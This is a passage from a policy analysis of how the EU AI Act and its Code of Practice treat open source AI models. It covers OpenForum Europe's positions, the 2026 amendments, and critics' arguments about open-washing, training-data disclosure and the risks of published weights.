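| Avoid registering every open model in the EU database | No such registration for ordinary general-purpose models | Met |
| No exemption for commercial components (accepted by the signers) | Recital 103 withholds the exemptions from monetised components | As in the draft |
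| No exemption for high-risk, banned or disclosure systems (accepted by the signers) | Article 2(12) makes the same exceptions | As in the draft |

The signers also lost the draft's protection for uploads to open repositories. The final recital provides only that uploading is not monetisation. The Commission's guidelines list uploading a general-purpose model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, which triggers the duties. A volunteer project therefore becomes a provider with duties just by publishing such a model.

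Overall, the Act is closer to the two-tier scheme in the July 2023 paper, which OFE did not sign, than to the April letter. It is more lenient than that scheme in one respect, because the July paper would have kept documentation among the basic requirements for open models on the market.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice gives model providers a ready-made way to show that they comply with the Act. Experts drafted it between late 2024 and mid-2025, and early on it caused a problem for open source developers that the Act had not.

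OpenForum Europe's *Understanding the AI Act & Open Source*, a post of 1 April 2025, objected to two requirements in the first two drafts of the Code because they would have made open source projects restrict how people use their models. Open Source Initiative made the same objection. A developer could not have met the requirements and remained open source, and the restrictions would have achieved little, since anyone who downloads a model can ignore them. Under the Commission's later guidelines, a developer who put a broad use restriction in a licence to satisfy the Code could also have lost the Act's exemptions.

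The third draft, of 11 March 2025, fixed both problems. Developers could now state in the model documentation form that a model has no acceptable use policy, and a copyright measure no longer applied to models under a free and open-source licence.

The two changes helped different groups. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the copyright part covered all general-purpose models, but the transparency part excluded open models that qualify for the Act's exemption. The copyright change therefore mattered to every open project that might sign, while the change to the form mattered mainly for open models with systemic risk and for projects that chose to fill it in anyway.

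The final Code of July 2025 kept the option of having no acceptable use policy. Its copyright provisions are slightly more demanding for open source developers than the third draft's. Developers should now warn users, in the documentation that comes with the model, that infringing uses are prohibited. Because the warning is outside the licence, the model can remain open source.

OSI attributes the March changes to its own feedback and to a letter it sent to the Code's chairs with like-minded organisations it doesn't name. In its post, OFE doesn't mention a letter or claim credit. It treats the Code as a stopgap and gives more weight to the technical standards that European standards bodies are writing. Developers who follow those standards will be legally presumed to comply with the Act, whereas following the Code does not create that presumption. OFE wants people with open source expertise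 to help draft the standards so that they don't repeat the Code's early mistake.

### The 2026 amendments and what applies now

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It did not change Articles 2(12), 53(2) or 54(6). It restated Article 25(4) and kept the open source exemption there, but made breaches of the paragraph punishable by fines, which gives publishers of open general-purpose models more reason to worry about those written agreements. It also softened the staff-training duty in Article 4 and removed the Commission's power to give the Code of Practice general validity.

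The biggest change for open source is a new ban. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such material without significant technical changes and lack reasonable safeguards. The exemption in Article 2(12) does not extend to banned practices, so the developer of an open source image generator has to consider safeguards too. A recital softens this by making what a provider must do when people get around the safeguards depend partly on how it released the system, with open source releases as the example. A model without an interface is arguably not yet an AI system, but a package that anyone can install and run probably is.

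In December 2026 the rules that matter to open source developers stand as follows:

- The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.
- The disclosure duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the content they generate as artificial.
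- The duties on high-risk systems, including the supplier agreements in Article 25(4), start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure is the limit, so a non-profit with almost no income could in theory face a fine of €15 million for having no copyright policy. Such a fine is very unlikely, because the Commission must keep penalties proportionate. The Commission also prefers to start with voluntary discussions and use its formal powers only if those are not enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

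The AI Office has nonetheless begun to use its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mätzler writes that the office now expects providers to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose or pose systemic risk, and to have the necessary documents ready. An open source developer has fewer documents to prepare, but must make the same check to know which ones.

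## What do critics say of the exemptions, and how has OpenForum Europe replied?

Some critics think the exemptions excuse open models from too much, and others think they are too narrow to help the people who develop open source AI. OFE has answered almost none of this directly. Only two of its known texts since the Act became law are relevant to the dispute: a 2024 statement on how to define open source AI and the April 2025 post on the Code of Practice. Neither mentions a critic. Most of the useful replies come from OFE's allies or from the Commission's guidelines, and some objections have had no reply.

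### Less paperwork than a closed model

One of the first objections came from an organisation that had signed the April 2023 letter with OFE. Within a week of the December deal, Paul Keller argued in Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) that the negotiators had solved the problem and then undermined their solution with an extra exemption for open source models. Their two tiers of duties were much like those Open Future and its partners had proposed in July. The basic duties were mostly documentation, which well-run open source projects produce anyway, so the exemption saved them very little work. But it allowed a secretive company to publish a model with less documentation than a closed competitor must keep, which gave it a reason to choose an open licence. Keller wanted to limit the exemption to AI systems.

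In April, Open Future asked Parliament to delete the sentence that excluded general-purpose models from the exemption, but by December it wanted them excluded. The change makes some sense, because the final deal included a lighter tier of rules for ordinary models, which Parliament's draft lacked. OFE is not known to have changed its position.

The official reply is in Recital 102, which treats a model as highly transparent if its parameters, architecture and instructions for use are public. This argument has some merit, because anyone can test a model they have downloaded, whereas a closed model's documentation goes to regulators and business customers and may never reach the public. But the weights don't replace the documentation, which also covers how the developer selected its data and looked for bias, and how much energy training used.

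The Open Source Initiative, an ally of OpenForum Europe, wrote in 2025 that systems meeting its own definition of open source AI already follow most of the Code of Practice. That is probably true of the best projects, but Keller was worried about the others. This objection holds, although the harm is likely to be small for ordinary models because the AI Office can still ask their providers for information. In its April 2025 post, OpenForum Europe noted that the recitals lighten the transparency duties for open source, but did not discuss whether those duties should be lighter.

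### Open-washing and the case of Llama

The Act does not define open source AI. In *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, a legal study from an Austrian software research centre, Kazeeva (2026) tried to derive a definition from the Act's text and found the text inconsistent. On one reading of Recital 102, either an open licence or the publication of certain information is enough, while Articles 53(2) and 54(6) require both. The articles should prevail, but they leave unclear whether "information on the model architecture" includes source code. Kazeeva expects companies to respond with "openish" models, which are open enough to qualify for the exemption but not to meet open source developers' standards.

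This is often called open-washing, which *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes as marketing a system as open, partly to influence regulators, while withholding what others need to examine or reuse it. The practice seems widespread. According to DataEthics.eu, a 2024 study of 45 generative systems by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse found that developers used the term "open source" far more freely than their releases justified.

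The best-documented case is Llama, Meta's family of models. According to Open Future's *The Mirage of Open-Source AI*, the Llama 2 licence forbade using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. It also excluded companies whose services had more than 700 million users when Llama 2 came out, in practice Meta's largest rivals. Later versions changed the licence, but the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* found that Llama 3 still failed the ordinary definition of open-source software, and accused Meta of "falsely promoting" it. A commenter on the Open Source Initiative's forum then complained that the Llama 4 licence shut Europeans out of its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

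The programmer Simon Willison, who notes that he is not a lawyer, finds it credible that the AI Act is at least part of the reason Meta used the label, since the exemptions don't depend on OSI's definition. Meta's lobbying gives this theory some support. Kazeeva recounts that in September 2023 Meta asked lawmakers to extend the exemption to "similarly permissive licences", which could have covered Llama's licence, but they did not do so.

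The Commission's guidelines have since dealt with much of this problem, because a licence with a limit on users, like that of Meta's Llama 2, now disqualifies a model however the provider advertises it. Enforcement is still a problem, because each provider judges for itself whether it qualifies, and a false claim may go unnoticed until the AI Office asks about it. *Europe and Open Source AI* (Baker, 2026), by a co-founder of Mozilla, which supports OFE, recommends that a public body make sure systems claiming the exemptions meet published criteria. The guidelines already contain such criteria for general-purpose models, so the useful part of the proposal is the checking. OFE has not said how it would police the exemptions.

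### OFE's yes-or-no test

In this debate, OFE backed a stricter definition, the Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative released on 28 October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. Developers must also publish what a person would need to modify the system: the parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

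Commentators disagree about how closely this definition matches the Act. Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* finds that it tracks Article 53(2) "rather closely", while Kazeeva sees a significant gap. Each is partly right, because the definition and the Act require nearly the same freedoms but differ on which materials a developer must publish.

| | AI Act exemption for general-purpose models | Open Source AI Definition |
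|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Must be public | Must be public |
| Training code | Not clearly required | Must be public and complete |
| Information on training data | Summary, required of every provider whether exempt or not | Complete description, with a list of sources |
| Training data itself | Not required | Not required in full |
| Charging for the model | Ends the exemption | Allowed |

In its statement, OpenForum Europe welcomed the definition and gave most weight to the principle that "Open Source is not a gradient, it is a binary." OFE argued that people either have the four freedoms or lack them, and that a scale of openness would distract from that question and disrupt open innovation. It supported the requirement for data information because nobody can understand a model by reading its parameters the way a programmer reads source code. Users who know what a model was trained on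 can look for unwanted bias and work out how to remove it. OFE conceded that some aspects of the text "will require further work" and that ideas about what data information must include will change, but it thought the definition was already good enough for the main cases.

A yes-or-no test suits a law, since a provider must know whether it has a duty, but it is less clear why grading openness would do harm. Baker proposes making the definition the minimum for public funding and giving more money to projects that publish more, as measured by the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. The framework ranks models by how many of their components are public. This would keep a firm line and still reward openness above it. OFE itself accepted that the line may need clarifying in new contexts, so its yes-or-no test also depends partly on judgement.

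The statement doesn't mention the AI Act, so it is at best an indirect reply to the critics. It is also awkward for a defender of the exemptions, because a model can qualify for them and still fail the test OFE endorsed. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) does discuss the exemptions. It argues that they assume open models will help research and growth, and that hidden limits on use defeat that purpose. Maris goes further and says that companies exploit the exemption's loose wording for open-washing.

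### Is "data information" enough?

Many open source developers think the definition is too lenient. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports that critics want the training data published, because without it nobody can fully reproduce a model or check how secure it is. Some compare the data to source code. Kazeeva adds a lawyer's complaint that phrases such as "sufficiently detailed" and "a skilled person" are vague enough to let a developer disclose very little.

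OFE's allies have given the fullest reply. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum asked what would happen if a dataset turned out to contain one copyrighted image. Under a rule that all data must be open, every model trained on that dataset would immediately stop being open source and could lose its exemptions under the AI Act. Privacy law creates a similar difficulty. A hospital can't publish its patients' records, but it can describe them well enough for another hospital to assemble a comparable dataset from its own records. The final text also tightened the wording from a "detailed" description of the data to a "complete" one.

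These are good reasons not to demand all the data, but weaker ones for letting a developer withhold data it could lawfully share. Maris told developers that the definition "mandates the sharing" of whatever can be shared, but the wording Kazeeva quotes requires a description and lists of where to obtain the data. An outsider who has only a description must also take the developer's word that it is accurate. OFE's position, that the current level of detail generally gives the right result, doesn't address this.

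Kazeeva also argues that only a few rich companies may in practice be able to use the freedom to modify a large model, however complete the published materials are. Anyone with a laptop can change and rebuild an ordinary program, but retraining a large model takes a data centre. Neither OFE nor the Open Source Initiative seems to have answered this objection.

### Weights that nobody can recall

During the trilogue, Muller and Rebrean argued against Parliament's draft on safety grounds in *AIA Trilogue Topics*, written for ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI. They argued that a component poses the same risks to health, safety and fundamental rights whatever its licence. Malicious people can use open components, and well-meaning people can also do harm with them. For example, if an exempt dataset under-represents some group, a company that builds a high-risk system on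 it may discriminate unintentionally.

They also doubted the economic argument for the exemption, because it could make open source less attractive in Europe. A company building a high-risk system has to show that its data and components are sound, so it may avoid undocumented ones. OFE is not known to have answered this, although its claims about economic growth were part of the case for exempting open source.

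The final Act includes some of what ALLAI wanted. The bans apply to open source, the exemption for models lists specific duties, and the Commission can move a model into the systemic-risk category. The Act does not include the strict definition ALLAI asked for.

Nobody can recall published weights, which may matter more as models improve. Kazeeva cites a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which accepted that publishing ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers but predicted that the balance would tip towards attackers as models become more capable. A recital in the AI Act, reproduced in Castro's *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI*, encourages early contact with the AI Office about planned open releases because compliance measures "may be more difficult to implement" afterwards.

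OFE's only known answer on safety is one it signed with others, Open Future's *Coalition letter on Open Source AIA* (2023). Besides their point about outside scrutiny, the signers argued that open development gives regulators expertise independent of the companies selling AI. They accepted that general-purpose AI carries risks that "warrant careful regulatory scrutiny". Two weeks later another signer, LAION, made "safety through transparency" the first of three arguments in its own appeal, *A CALL TO PROTECT OPEN-SOURCE AI IN EUROPE* (2023). Baker argues more sharply that closed systems keep mistakes hidden and make security a matter of trusting a brand.

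Kazeeva borrows a distinction from the American cybersecurity agency CISA between harms that the person running a model doesn't want, such as bias or a security hole, and harms that are deliberate. Openness helps with the first kind, since outsiders find the fault and users have every reason to install the corrected version. It helps less with the second, because researchers may discover that an open model is useful for an attack, but an attacker will keep the old copy. CISA replies that attackers often get such tools anyway, which is more persuasive for small programs than for models that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. The letter's argument is therefore strong for unintended harms but does little to address misuse.

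The question has become more pressing because open-weight models are now widely used. According to Baker, the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, were all open models from Chinese firms on 14 July 2026. Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the previous year. Kazeeva cites Stanford figures showing that the gap between American and Chinese models on major benchmarks shrank from double digits in 2023 to almost zero in 2024. These figures are evidence against the idea that open models are too weak to matter, though they don't measure how much a model would help an attacker.

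The systemic-risk rule covers some of these models, and an open licence or a Chinese developer does not exempt a model that is on the EU market. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which puts it at nearly four times the threshold of 10^25 operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its V3 model to build the one that startled the industry in early 2025. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

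Training compute is therefore a rough guide to what a model can do. It is rougher still for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, because the guidelines don't require the developer to count the compute used to train the stronger model. For efficient open models, the Commission's power to designate models that fall below the threshold probably matters more than the threshold itself.

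Another gap is that someone who fine-tunes an open model to strip out its safeguards will normally take on no duties, because the change falls far below the guidelines' limit for modifications. The original developer is expected to foresee such changes but can't prevent them. Neither OFE nor its allies have offered a good answer to this.

### Too narrow to be worth having

Kazeeva mainly complains that the exemptions do too little. Kazeeva counts two affected articles out of the Act's 113, leaving out the exemption for component suppliers. Most of the paperwork the exemptions remove describes things a genuinely open project publishes anyway. Kazeeva concludes that the Act applies almost in full to open source AI and discourages people from building it in Europe.

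This seems to conflict with the warning about "openish" models, since a worthless exemption would not tempt any company. The two complaints are compatible if the exemption is worth most to the companies that disclose least, as Keller argued.

Kazeeva also argues that the exemption mainly benefits providers outside the EU, who no longer need a representative in the EU. But European providers never needed one, so the exemption removes an extra requirement that only foreign providers faced. The stronger objection is that regulators lose a local contact who could answer for the model.

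Kazeeva recommends basing the legal definition on the Open Source AI Definition and adding tax breaks and protection from liability. Kazeeva cites China as more welcoming to open source, but the Chinese text is a draft model law and may never take effect in that form. California, which Kazeeva also examines, does not exempt open models from its 2025 law on frontier AI.

OFE heard these arguments early, when Kazeeva presented them at its 2024 symposium. In the abstract of *The EU AI Act and the Future of Open Source AI*, Kazeeva (2024) objected that excluding models that make money misinterprets the word "free", which in free software has always meant freedom, not price. Hosting the presentation does not mean that OFE agreed, and it has published no response. Its April 2025 post quotes the rule on monetisation without comment.

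Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually favours light regulation of technology, is more worried about complexity. He sees no reason for the law to favour open source companies, which can comply like anyone else. Complying is harder for scattered volunteers with no company behind them. He also feared that developers would lose the exemption if they sold technical support, but the guidelines have since largely removed that worry.

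They are less helpful about who is responsible when many people build a model together. The provider will "usually" be the project's coordinator, but it may be the whole group, and the Commission will decide case by case. A volunteer who agrees to coordinate a large enough model could therefore become legally responsible for its copyright policy. OFE pressed the Commission about volunteers' liability under the Cyber Resilience Act, but is not known to have done so under the AI Act.
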